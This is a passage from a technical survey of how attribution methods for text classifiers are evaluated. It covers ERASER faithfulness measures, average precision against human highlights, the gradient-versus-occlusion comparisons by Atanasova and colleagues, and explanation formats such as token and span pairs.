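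A count of changed predictions ignores changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same. If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.98 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.43 in ERASER but 0 in the count. If the three classes start at 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, and the first falls to 0.35 while the second rises to 0.41, comprehensiveness is 0.05 in ERASER but 1 in the count. The count therefore depends more on inputs for which the model's confidence was already low.

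The study describes sufficiency in two opposite directions. The equation records a 1 when the top tokens alone preserve the prediction, so higher values are better. The captions of the detailed figures in the appendix describe lower values as better, which fits a count of predictions that change. One version is 1 minus the other, so confusing them reverses the ranking of the methods. Readers can use the random ranking to check which version a figure shows. Sun and colleagues report that single-token explanations consistently beat the random ranking on sufficiency, so higher values are better if the single-token bars are above the random bars, and lower values are better if they are below.

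The equation resembles post-hoc accuracy, and this resemblance may have caused the confusion. Post-hoc accuracy is the accuracy a model retains when it sees only the top-scored parts of the input, and higher is better. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) used it alongside the ERASER measures in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*.

| Measure | Change to the input | What the score records | Better |
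|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, DeYoung and colleagues | remove top tokens | fall in the probability of the predicted class | higher |
| Sufficiency, DeYoung and colleagues | keep only top tokens | fall in the probability of the predicted class | lower |
| Faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues | mask top tokens, from 0% to 100% | area under the F1 curve | lower |
| Comprehensiveness, Sun and colleagues | mask top tokens | share of predictions that change | higher |
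| Sufficiency, Sun and colleagues | mask all but top tokens | equation: share that stay the same; captions: apparently the share that change | equation: higher; captions: lower |

All of these versions run the model on texts with missing or masked words, which may differ from anything in its training data.

### Scoring the four-token example

The same subtraction works for the four-token example, although its output is not a probability. Removing a token means setting it to zero. With all four tokens present, the output is 1.6. The gradient gives a, b and c a score of zero, so the table ranks them alphabetically. The last row averages over all 24 possible orders of the tokens.

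| Ranking | Output lost after removing the top 1 / 2 / 3 | Average (higher is better) | Output lost when keeping only the top 1 / 2 / 3 | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: d, a, b, c | 0.2 / 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.53 | 1.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion: c, d, a, b | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.53 | 1.2 / 1.0 / 0 | 0.73 |
| IG: a, b, c, d | 0 / 1.0 / 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.47 |
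| Random ranking | 0.15 / 0.47 / 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.47 / 0.15 | 0.52 |

IG has the best average sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The gradient and occlusion methods tie on both metrics, scoring barely better than the random ranking on comprehensiveness and clearly worse on sufficiency. Both methods rank d above a and b, although a or b alone would preserve most of the output.

The results are less consistent at individual cut-offs. With one token removed, occlusion has the best comprehensiveness and IG the worst, because removing token a changes nothing while b is still there. For sufficiency, IG is best with one token, the gradient with two and occlusion with three. Any of the three methods could therefore appear best in a study that reported only one of these cut-offs.

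Part of the conflict comes from the measures themselves. The best pair of tokens for comprehensiveness is a and b, because removing them lowers the output by 1.0. The best pair for sufficiency is a and c (or b and c), because keeping only those two lowers the output by just 0.2, whereas a and b provide redundant evidence. A ranking has only one top pair, so no ranking can be best on both measures at two tokens.

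The gradient's result also depends on how ties are broken. The order d, a, c, b fits its scores equally well, but it lowers average comprehensiveness from 0.53 to 0.33. Exact ties are rare in a real network, though they can occur when a method gives many tokens a score of zero.

Counting changed predictions, as Sun and colleagues do, can again change which method ranks first, although IG still ranks first on both measures in this example. Suppose the model predicts "positive" whenever the output is above 0.8. Over the three cut-offs, removing the top tokens changes the prediction twice for IG, once for the gradient and never for occlusion. Keeping only the top tokens preserves the prediction three times for IG, twice for the gradient and once for occlusion.

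But if the decision boundary moves to 1.1 while the scores and rankings stay the same, removing the top tokens changes the prediction twice for both IG and occlusion and once for the gradient. Keeping only the top tokens preserves the prediction twice for the gradient and once each for IG and occlusion. The gradient then does best on sufficiency by this count, although its average loss of output is much larger than IG's.

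### Average precision and the score of a random ranking

Agreement with human annotations usually takes the form of average precision, which both Atanasova and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use. To compute it, one goes down the ranking and stops at each token that people marked. The precision at that point is the share of tokens so far that are marked. Average precision is the mean of these values:

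average precision = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the precision after i tokens and Rᵢ is the recall, the share of all marked tokens found so far. Recall rises only at marked tokens, so the other positions add nothing to the sum. A score of 1 means every marked token ranks above every unmarked one. The mean over all inputs is called mean average precision, or MAP.

If annotators mark a and b in the four-token example, IG ranks them in positions 1 and 2, for an average precision of 1.0. The gradient ranks them in positions 2 and 3, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, for an average of 0.58. Occlusion ranks them in positions 3 and 4, where precision is 1/3 and 2/4, for an average of 0.42. Other annotations give quite different results.

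| Marked tokens | IG | Gradient | Occlusion | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| c and d | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| a only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| b only | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The order of the methods reverses when the annotator marks c and d instead of a and b, although the model and the rankings stay the same. Tokens a and b are interchangeable in the model and have equal IG scores, but in the last two rows IG gets 1.00 when the annotator marks a and 0.50 when the annotator marks b.

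The random scores in this table look surprisingly high. If n is the number of tokens and m the number that people marked, the expected average precision of a random ranking is:

(m − 1)/(n − 1) + Hₙ × (n − m) / (n(n − 1)), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For long texts this is close to m/n, the share of marked tokens. For short texts it is noticeably higher, because a marked token sometimes ranks first by chance and contributes a full 1. Applying the formula to the average text lengths in the datasets of Atanasova and colleagues gives values close to the random scores they report.

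| Dataset | Tokens per input | Marked tokens | Share marked | Random score, formula | Random score, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Movie Reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 7% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 49% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Raw scores from different datasets are not comparable because the random score varies between them. For BERT, gradient times input with the L2 norm scored 0.193 on film reviews, where the random score was 0.079. The averaged version scored 0.620 on tweets, where the random score was 0.573. Although the second result is three times as large, both are only about a tenth of the way from the random score to a perfect 1.

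Sun and colleagues report a more extreme case. For BERT on natural language inference, IG's score of 70.74% was high but still below the 76.33% from their random ranking of single tokens. The random score is probably so high because their annotations mark many more words per sentence pair than e-SNLI's do.

ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. For models that select a fixed piece of text instead of scoring every token, it also counts overlapping spans, treating a selected span as a match if the tokens it shares with a marked span make up more than half of all the tokens the two cover. If the marked span is "holds a stick", then "a stick" would match (two tokens out of three) but "stick" would not.

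### How people annotated the datasets

A method's agreement score depends on what the annotators had to do. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) recruited 6,325 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers knew the correct label when they highlighted words, then wrote an explanation using those words. Training pairs have one annotation each, while validation and test pairs have three.

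The highlighting rules differed by label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs, and at least one in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. One neutral pair has a premise about a child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and a hypothesis about a young mother playing with her daughter. The written explanation is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". Workers could not highlight "child" or "woman" because both words are in the premise, so a method that ranks them highly scores lower even if the model made this comparison.

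The instructions also led to many incomplete highlights. Camburu and colleagues encouraged workers to name every element that contributed to a neutral or contradiction label, but accepted explanations that named only one. They asked workers to concentrate on the less obvious elements and to leave out words that both sentences share. Workers did worst on entailment, where they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. In a manual check of 1,000 written explanations, the error rate was 19.55% for entailment and 9.62% overall. Camburu and colleagues attribute this partly to workers' incentive to write short answers, which often covered only one argument.

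Ray Choudhury and colleagues give the example of the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking". The sentences conflict over who is moving and how. Either conflict is enough for the contradiction label, so an e-SNLI worker could highlight only "women" and "men". The two conflicts are redundant cues, like a and b in the four-token example. A model may use both, or only the one the worker left out.

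Ray Choudhury and colleagues required more of the annotators for their dataset, SpanEx, which covers 3,865 natural language inference pairs and 3,206 fact-checking pairs. Three professional annotators worked on each pair after training on 200 examples from each task. They saw the correct label, linked spans in one text to spans in the other, and classified each link as a synonym, an antonym or a more general term. A contradiction must have at least one antonym link, and in an entailment pair every word of the hypothesis must belong to a link. In the example above, the annotators would link both "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". Software added links between identical words and flagged spans without a counterpart.

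Even these trained annotators often chose different evidence. Among the shortest links in the inference pairs, 4,046 came from only one annotator, 2,560 from two and 831 from all three. Small differences in where a span begins or ends explain only part of this disagreement. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues required only one shared token in each span, all three annotators still agreed on only 1,334 of the 6,834 links. The researchers conclude that the annotators' reasons complement each other at this level, so one annotator's marks are a sample of the possible evidence.

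Movie Reviews shows how much the annotation instructions matter. The original annotators marked text that supported a review's positive or negative label, but not necessarily all of it. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in the test reviews. Marked text makes up 7.45% of the original validation set and 19.10% of a set of 50 exhaustively marked reviews. The two sets contain different reviews, but a difference this large probably reflects the instructions. For a typical review of 774 tokens, moving from the lower share to the higher one would raise the expected average precision of a random ranking from about 0.08 to about 0.20.

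The share of highlighted words also depends on how one counts. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that annotators highlighted 18% of the words in e-SNLI, close to the 19% implied by the token counts of Atanasova and colleagues. ERASER's figure for the validation set is 25.6%. ERASER treats premise and hypothesis as separate documents and counts only the relevant ones, so it probably leaves out the premises of neutral pairs, which contain no highlights.

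Disagreement among annotators also limits how closely one can expect a method to match human annotations. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority vote and found an average F1 of 0.80 on both e-SNLI and Movie Reviews. Each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, so agreement between independent annotators would probably be lower.

### The case for and against human agreement

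Atanasova and colleagues measure human agreement because they assume that explanations close to human reasoning are easier for users to understand. The measure is practical for this limited purpose. The highlights already exist, so testing a new method requires no new participants, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. Studies that ask people to judge explanations directly are expensive, and Atanasova and colleagues note that the judges often disagree with one another. Calculating agreement also doesn't require running the model on masked text.

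This measure does not test whether users understand such explanations better. Sun and colleagues recommend human studies to check that their automatic measures, including this one, correspond to how useful an explanation is in practice.

A more ambitious argument is that good models rely on much the same evidence as people, so agreement with people is also a sign of faithfulness. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the premise. They removed human-linked spans from the inputs of six BERT and RoBERTa models and compared the fall in confidence with the effect of removing random phrases. They divided each score by the number of tokens removed because the human links have no ranking and vary in length.

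For the shortest links, removing the type of link that should decide the label (such as antonyms for a contradiction) reduced confidence more than removing random phrases. The effect was also larger for links that more annotators had chosen. For entailment in the inference data, however, pairing one human span with a random phrase had a larger effect than the complete human link. For longer spans in the fact-checking data, random phrases mostly had the larger effect, perhaps because the human spans included unnecessary words.

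These results make it more likely that a competent model uses the words people mark. But they are averages, and an attribution method has to explain individual predictions. The two models that relied least on the human links in fact-checking also had the lowest F1 scores on the annotated examples, 68.9% and 46.8%, so the argument is weakest for the models that most need explaining.

One argument against measuring agreement with human annotations is that a model can easily reach the right label for reasons no annotator would give. Camburu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that saw only the hypothesis chose the correct label 67% of the time, because some words are much more common with one label. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. When Camburu and colleagues trained a similar model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, only about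 7 of the first 100 were correct, compared with 66 correct labels from a model trained to predict them. If a classifier relies on "sleeping", a faithful attribution method should highlight that word, and the method's agreement score will fall whenever the annotators marked something else.

One reply is that these models had no access to the premise, so the experiment shows what a classifier could do rather than what BERT does. The results on SpanEx partly support this reply. But we cannot tell from the agreement score alone which kind of model we are dealing with.

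Another objection, raised in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), is that the e-SNLI highlights are a by-product of collecting written explanations and are not explanations in themselves. For example, highlighting "women" and "men" does not express that the two exclude each other. This matters less for attribution methods, which also score words without stating how they relate. A more serious problem is that the highlights are incomplete, so methods lose points for finding valid evidence that an annotator left out. Exhaustive annotation reduces this problem, but it is expensive and exists for far fewer texts.

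High agreement with human annotations can also have causes unrelated to the explanation of a particular prediction. According to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, a large share of the highlighted words in e-SNLI are nouns, verbs and adjectives. A rule that always highlighted such words would probably agree with the annotations better than a random ranking, without using the model, so it would be a useful second control.

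Atanasova and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones, which have random weights and have learned nothing about the task. For BERT on e-SNLI, gradient times input with the L2 norm scored 0.624 with training and 0.254 without it. The untrained score was slightly below the random ranking's 0.297, so the agreement clearly comes from training. For the LSTM, the plain gradient with the L2 norm scored 0.502 with training and 0.410 without it, so more than half of its advantage over the random ranking was present without training.

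The method that agrees best with human annotations is often not the most faithful. In ERASER's comparison of attention, the gradient and LIME, attention had the highest human agreement on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. Sun and colleagues also found that span pairs agreed better with people than single tokens did but were less comprehensive. LIME scored best on both measures for e-SNLI in ERASER, so the two don't always conflict, but they do so often enough that selecting a method by human agreement alone could mean choosing a less faithful one.

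A low agreement score can therefore mean that the method failed, as with occlusion's 0.42 when annotators mark a and b, or that it correctly described a model that relies on different words than people do. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the model beyond the annotations, such as a faithfulness test or a test on a model built to rely on known words.

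## Comparing gradient and occlusion methods on five properties

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods explain text classifiers best. Earlier comparisons had usually varied at most two of the task, the type of network and the group of attribution methods. This study varied all three and evaluated three properties besides faithfulness and human agreement. It didn't include integrated gradients, so it compared gradients with occlusion and other methods that perturb the text.

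### Tasks, networks and methods

The three tasks are inference on e-SNLI, sentiment in film reviews and sentiment in tweets. The three networks are BERT; a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words; and an LSTM, which processes the text in order and keeps a memory of earlier words. For each of the nine combinations of task and network, Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting weights, or seeds, and kept five untrained copies as controls. The results are averages over the five copies.

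BERT was the most accurate network on every task, with F1 scores of 0.89 on e-SNLI, 0.86 on film reviews and 0.78 on tweets. The CNN scored 0.77, 0.77 and 0.73.

The gradient methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation, each with averaging and with the L2 norm. Guided Backpropagation lets only non-negative gradients pass back through ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. BERT normally uses a different activation function, which would explain why Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient give nearly the same results for BERT with the L2 norm. The other methods were occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling, which approximates Shapley values.

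### Confidence indication and the two consistency tests

Confidence indication is how well the scores reveal the model's confidence in its prediction. The idea is that a confident model has found strong evidence for one class, so its tokens should have high scores for that class and low scores for the others. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score every token once for each class.
2. For each token, subtract its scores for the other classes from its score for the predicted class. With three classes, take the largest, smallest and average difference.
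3. Add up these differences over all the tokens.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the model's confidence from the totals, and measure its average error on texts it has not seen.

A lower error is better. BERT's confidence is nearly always high, so the regression can do well by always predicting the average. On e-SNLI, all nine versions of the methods have errors between 0.068 and 0.080, compared with 0.087 for a random ranking. Atanasova and colleagues therefore also balanced the regression's training data by repeating examples with low confidence, which spread the errors much further apart.

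Rationale consistency measures whether models that process the same text similarly also receive similar explanations. To test this, Atanasova and colleagues took pairs of copies of a model and measured the distance between their internal activations and the distance between their explanations. Including untrained copies ensured that some pairs were far apart. They then computed Spearman's correlation between the two distances, which depends only on their rank order and runs from −1 to 1, with higher values indicating greater consistency.

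Dataset consistency applies the same test to one model and pairs of different texts. Comparing all pairs would take too long, so the study used the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and 2,000 others chosen at random.

Both tests assume that similar activations mean similar reasoning. Atanasova and colleagues chose activations because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But they average the activations over layers and units, which could hide differences in how the models process a text.

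### Results for BERT on e-SNLI

The table shows all five properties for BERT on e-SNLI. The masking area is the area under the F1 curve as more of the top-scored tokens are masked.

| Method | Human agreement (higher is better) | Masking area (lower) | Confidence error, balanced (lower) | Rationale consistency (higher) | Dataset consistency (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.297 | 56.05 | 0.276 | −0.004 | 0.047 |
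| Plain gradient, averaged | 0.614 | 37.98 | 0.269 | 0.356 | 0.378 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.615 | 38.01 | 0.259 | 0.297 | 0.027 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.356 | 56.98 | 0.242 | −0.102 | 0.319 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 | 37.05 | 0.258 | 0.311 | 0.399 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.24 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 56.05 | 0.158 | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.14 | 0.136 | 0.519 | 0.372 |

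Gradient times input with the L2 norm scores best on both human agreement and masking area. Occlusion scores well above the random ranking on human agreement but barely differs from it on masking area, so it found many of the words people marked but not the words whose removal hurt the model most. This may be because occlusion replaced tokens with zeros, while the faithfulness test replaced them with mask tokens.

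The order reverses for confidence indication, where LIME and Shapley sampling score much higher than the other methods, occlusion comes next, and the gradient methods score close to the random ranking. LIME also has the best rationale consistency.

### Results across all nine combinations

The next table counts how often gradient times input with the L2 norm beat occlusion across the nine combinations of task and network.

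| Property | Gradient times input better | Occlusion better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking area | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence error, balanced | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rationale consistency | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Dataset consistency | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The advantage in human agreement varies widely. For the LSTM, the scores are 0.511 against 0.358 on e-SNLI, but 0.697 against 0.694 on tweets, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. On film reviews, occlusion scored between 0.086 and 0.091 for all three networks, barely above the random ranking's 0.079, perhaps because long reviews are redundant.

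Shapley sampling beat occlusion on confidence indication in all nine combinations, possibly because of how the measure works. Exact Shapley values satisfy completeness, so the total difference in attributions between two classes nearly equals the difference between the model's outputs for them, and the confidence depends directly on those outputs.

The CNN results fit this explanation. The CNN is linear except for its ReLU units and max pooling, so its gradient-times-input scores add up to the output apart from a constant term. With averaging, which preserves the signs, gradient times input had the lowest balanced error of all the methods for the CNN on film reviews (0.071) and tweets (0.135). With the L2 norm, which discards the signs, the errors were 0.160 and 0.248. IG also satisfies completeness, so it would probably do well on this property if its scores were summed over the embedding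 dimensions.

No method consistently scored best on rationale consistency. Atanasova and colleagues write that occlusion was best for the LSTM on all tasks, but their results show this only for film reviews, where occlusion scored 0.498 and Shapley sampling was next with 0.382. On e-SNLI, LIME was marginally ahead of occlusion (0.700 against 0.697), and on tweets the averaged plain gradient was well ahead (0.667 against 0.454). The researchers suggest that simple perturbation methods may explain LSTMs best because they don't use the model's internals, but the evidence for this is weaker than their text implies.

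Dataset consistency depended heavily on the network. For the CNN on film reviews, gradient times input with the L2 norm scored 0.428 and occlusion −0.357. For the LSTM on the same reviews, occlusion scored 0.429 and gradient times input −0.175. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling scored higher than every gradient method for the LSTM on all three tasks, so the paper's summary that these three methods did worse on every property except confidence indication is too broad.

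### Averaging, the L2 norm and signs

Replacing the L2 norm with averaging can matter more than replacing a gradient method with occlusion. For BERT on e-SNLI, averaging lowered the human agreement of gradient times input from 0.624 to 0.356, while occlusion scored 0.537. Averaging also raised the masking area from 37.05 to 56.98, slightly worse than that of a random ranking.

In contrast, the two versions of the plain gradient had almost the same human agreement and masking area, probably because the software takes the absolute value of each derivative before averaging, so positive and negative values can't cancel. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* gives this explanation for a similar pattern in its own results.

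The signs of the scores may also account for much of the apparent advantage of gradient methods in faithfulness. The same four versions had the lowest masking areas in all nine combinations: the plain gradient with averaging and with the L2 norm, and gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation with the L2 norm. If the plain gradient does use absolute values, these four are the only versions that cannot give a token a negative score. The other five include two gradient methods, the averaged forms of gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation, so the results divide by whether scores are signed rather than by whether the method uses gradients or perturbation.

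It isn't obvious why unsigned scores should do better. A signed ranking first removes the tokens that support a class and leaves those that count against it, which should reduce performance quickly. The study doesn't rank tokens by the absolute value of their occlusion scores, so it can't separate the effect of occlusion from the effect of the signs.

### Doubtful entries and the random ranking

For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley sampling and the random ranking have the same masking area (56.05) and standard deviation (0.71). The same entries appear in the conference version by Atanasova and colleagues and in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study as a chapter.

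None of the three versions explains the match. Two different rankings are very unlikely to agree to four digits on both the average and the standard deviation, and these two differ clearly on film reviews (65.84 and 49.26) and tweets (52.99 and 56.45). A copying error is the most likely explanation, but the published numbers don't show which entry is wrong, so we can't safely conclude from them that Shapley sampling was no better than chance on e-SNLI.

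The plain gradient's dataset consistency of 0.027 with the L2 norm may be another error. With averaging it was 0.378, and the two versions have similar scores on most other properties. The L2 version also has a slightly higher average over all five properties, 0.781 against 0.772, which would be hard to explain if its dataset consistency were really that low.

A more general problem is that the study reports only one random masking area per task, not one per network, even though the area depends on how accurate the network was before masking. On film reviews the LSTM started with an F1 score of only 0.57, so a low area was almost guaranteed. All nine versions of the methods had areas between 35.87 and 46.00, below the random ranking's 49.26, but a random ranking for the LSTM itself might have had a similar area.

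The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Atanasova and colleagues found that the CNN had the best faithfulness scores with seven of the nine versions, and suggest that its simple structure makes it easier to explain. But the CNN also had a lower F1 score than BERT. Scaling BERT's area of 37.05 on e-SNLI by the ratio of their F1 scores gives about 31.9, almost the same as the CNN's 31.55. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the CNN's lower F1 score could explain the difference.

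The film review results are also less certain than the others because the test set has only 199 reviews. For BERT, the plain gradient with the L2 norm had a masking area of 49.05 and a standard deviation of 9.16 between seeds, so it was indistinguishable from the random ranking. Occlusion's area of 69.00 was clearly worse than random. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the reviews average about 835, so the end of many reviews probably never reached the model.

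For the CNN on film reviews, even the random ranking had a rationale consistency of 0.426, when it should have been close to zero. The best method scored 0.585. Something other than explanation quality must have raised these correlations, possibly text length, if it affects both distances.

### Computing cost

Atanasova and colleagues also measured how many arithmetic operations each method needs. The absolute figures are hard to interpret. The reported count for a gradient on e-SNLI is about 54,000, but a single pass through BERT takes billions of operations, so the figures may be in a larger unit. The ratios are more useful, so the table gives those for BERT, relative to gradient times input with the L2 norm.

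| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 120 | 12 |
| LIME | 4 | 750 | 570 |
| Shapley sampling | 330 | 4,500 | 260 |

Occlusion's relative compute rises with the length of the text, as its number of passes would suggest. LIME, by contrast, uses far more compute on tweets than on e-SNLI, although tweets are shorter. The study may have used different numbers of altered texts for the two tasks.

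Using 12 times as much compute as a gradient is rarely a problem for a single short text, but it matters more for someone explaining every prediction on a large set of long documents.

### Are gradient methods best overall?

The claim that gradient methods are best rests mainly on an average. Atanasova and colleagues rescaled the scores for each property to a range from 0 to 1, then averaged the five scores for each combination of task and network. A gradient method with the L2 norm came first in seven of the nine combinations. LIME came first and a gradient method second in the other two, BERT on e-SNLI (0.809 against 0.796 for gradient times input) and the CNN on tweets (0.681 against 0.636).

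This result depends on the L2 norm. Gradient times input had a higher average than occlusion in all nine combinations with the L2 norm, but in only four with averaging over the embedding dimensions (all three for the CNN and one for BERT). The study supports the narrower conclusion that gradient methods with unsigned scores had the best averages.

The average also weights the five properties equally, so human agreement counts as much as faithfulness, although the study warns against confusing the two. If a method does poorly on confidence indication, a high average is of little use to someone who wants explanations that reveal when a model is unsure.

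The random ranking's results are another reason for caution. For BERT on film reviews, it averaged 0.517, higher than occlusion (0.323), Shapley sampling (0.481) and the averaged version of gradient times input (0.432). A random ranking contains no information about the model, so the average can't be a reliable measure of quality for that task.

### Later comparisons that include integrated gradients

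*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* compares the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG and occlusion in one experiment. It tests faithfulness by translating the text instead of removing words, to avoid running the model on incomplete texts. If a multilingual model treats an English sentence and its German translation alike, a faithful method should give matching words similar scores.

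The experiment used two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, each trained on English inference data with three seeds. Each attribution method scored the words of every English sentence pair and of its translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. Software then matched the translated words to the English ones, so that the scores of "20" and "Uhr" in German, for example, both counted towards "8pm" in English. The measure is the average Spearman correlation between the English scores and the matched scores from the translations, and a higher value is better.

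The table gives results for explanations of the top predicted class. Occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME produce one score per word, so they have no separate L2 version.

| Method | Averaged, or single score | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| IG | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Occlusion | 0.148 | – |
| Shapley sampling | 0.228 | – |
| LIME | 0.042 | – |

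The paper concludes that gradient methods are usually more faithful than perturbation methods, as the 2020 study did. But the same division between signed and unsigned scores appears here. IG is far ahead of occlusion with the L2 norm and only slightly ahead with averaging. Among the signed scores, Shapley sampling is best and gradient times input scores close to zero.

Explaining the model's loss (its error relative to the correct label) instead of the top class raised averaged IG to 0.244, occlusion to 0.205 and Shapley sampling to 0.274, without changing their order. IG with the L2 norm fell to 0.564.

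This test avoids incomplete texts, but consistency between translations doesn't prove faithfulness, because a rule that always highlighted nouns would also do well. Unsigned scores may have a similar advantage if they partly reflect which kinds of words a model is generally sensitive to. Agreement between this test and the masking test is therefore further evidence for the L2 norm, but not conclusive evidence.

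More recent results on transformers are mixed. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), exact Shapley values and SHAP did consistently well on all measures and text datasets, outperforming gradient methods. The measures test whether masked inputs can preserve or reverse the model's predictions. Shapley values also come from masking inputs, which may give them an advantage, but that can't fully explain the result because Shapley sampling did poorly on the 2020 masking test. The quality of the approximation may also matter, since a small number of random perturbations gives noisy scores.

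*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares IG, gradient times input, attention and LIME on two datasets, one of them in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). On the Hinglish data, LIME agreed best with human annotations, with a token-level F1 of 0.45, but masking the tokens it ranked highest reduced the model's confidence relatively little. Gradient methods were more consistently faithful across languages. The faithfulness results agree with the 2020 results for BERT, but the human agreement results are the reverse of those for BERT on e-SNLI, where LIME was behind occlusion and the L2 gradient methods.

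## Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the format

The comparisons so far scored single tokens, so they can't show how much of an explanation's quality comes from its format. *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) varied the format as well as the method, testing all nine pairings on two datasets and two models (36 combinations). The 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference version report the same experiments.

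The datasets are SNLI, the inference dataset to which e-SNLI adds human highlights, and FEVER, where the task is to classify whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The models are the base versions of BERT and BART. BERT has 12 encoder layers, which process the text, while BART has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, which can generate text. The models' F1 scores on the test sets are between 0.85 and 0.89. Shapley values take a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues explained samples of 4,000 inputs from each training, validation and test set.

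### Nine ways of computing a score

The table shows how the study computes scores for each combination of method and format.

| Method | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Kernel SHAP, an approximation | Bivariate Shapley | groups of Bivariate Shapley scores |
| Attention | weight between the token and the first token of the text | weight between the two tokens | groups of those weights |
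| IG | gradients along a path, for each embedding | Layer-wise Attention Attribution | groups of those attributions |

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. The attention scores all come from the most important head in the last layer, so the scores for single tokens and token pairs at least use weights from the same source. But IG uses a different algorithm for pairs, Layer-wise Attention Attribution, which scores the attention links in each layer and then combines the layers.

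Shapley values also change meaning when they score pairs of tokens. Bivariate Shapley measures what one token adds to the output when the other is already present, and the study averages the two directions. In the four-token example, a and b have the highest ordinary Shapley values, at 0.5 each. As a pair, they score zero, because neither adds anything once the other is present. The highest-scoring pairs are a with c and b with c, at about 0.18. Those are the best pairs for sufficiency, but the best pair for comprehensiveness is a with b, which ranks last.

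### Building span pairs

The Louvain algorithm builds span pairs from the token-pair scores, using the scores as link strengths. Every link joins a word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis.

The algorithm starts with every token in its own group. It moves a token into another group if this increases modularity, which compares the share of total link strength within groups with the share expected by chance. When no move increases modularity, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. Neighbouring words in the same final group form a span.

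In the study's text, a span pair's score is the average of its token-pair scores, but the printed formula divides their sum by the number of tokens in the two spans, which favors longer spans. Suppose "holds", "a" and "stick" have scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7 with "empty-handed", and "dressed" has a score of 0.5 with "walking". Averaging gives 0.4 for "holds a stick" with "empty-handed" and 0.5 for "dressed" with "walking", so the shorter pair ranks first. The formula gives 1.2/4 = 0.30 and 0.5/2 = 0.25, which reverses the order. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which version the published code uses.

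### Equalising the number of tokens

The number of distinct tokens in each input's top span pairs sets the limit for all three formats. Sun and colleagues use the top three span pairs for the faithfulness tests and the top one for simulatability.

Suppose the top span pair is "holds a stick" with "empty-handed", which contains four words. The single-token format then gets its four highest-scoring words, and the token-pair format gets pairs from the top of its ranking until they contain four distinct words. The word counts can't always match exactly. For example, if the top two token pairs are "stick" with "empty-handed" and "holds" with "empty-handed", they contain three distinct words, and adding "dressed" with "walking" would bring the total to five.

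This procedure masks the same number of tokens in all three formats for a given method, but that number may differ between methods. Each method has its own token-pair scores and therefore its own span pairs. If Sun and colleagues counted the tokens separately for each method, as the definition implies, a method that produced longer spans would have more tokens masked in all three formats. Masking more tokens usually changes more predictions, so that method could score better on comprehensiveness without ranking tokens better.

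### Simulatability

Simulatability originally meant how well people can predict a model's output from its explanations. Sun and colleagues replace the people with a second model, called an agent, which has the same architecture as the original. The agent learns to reproduce the original model's predictions, including its mistakes. One agent sees only the text, and another also sees the explanations. The score is the difference between them:

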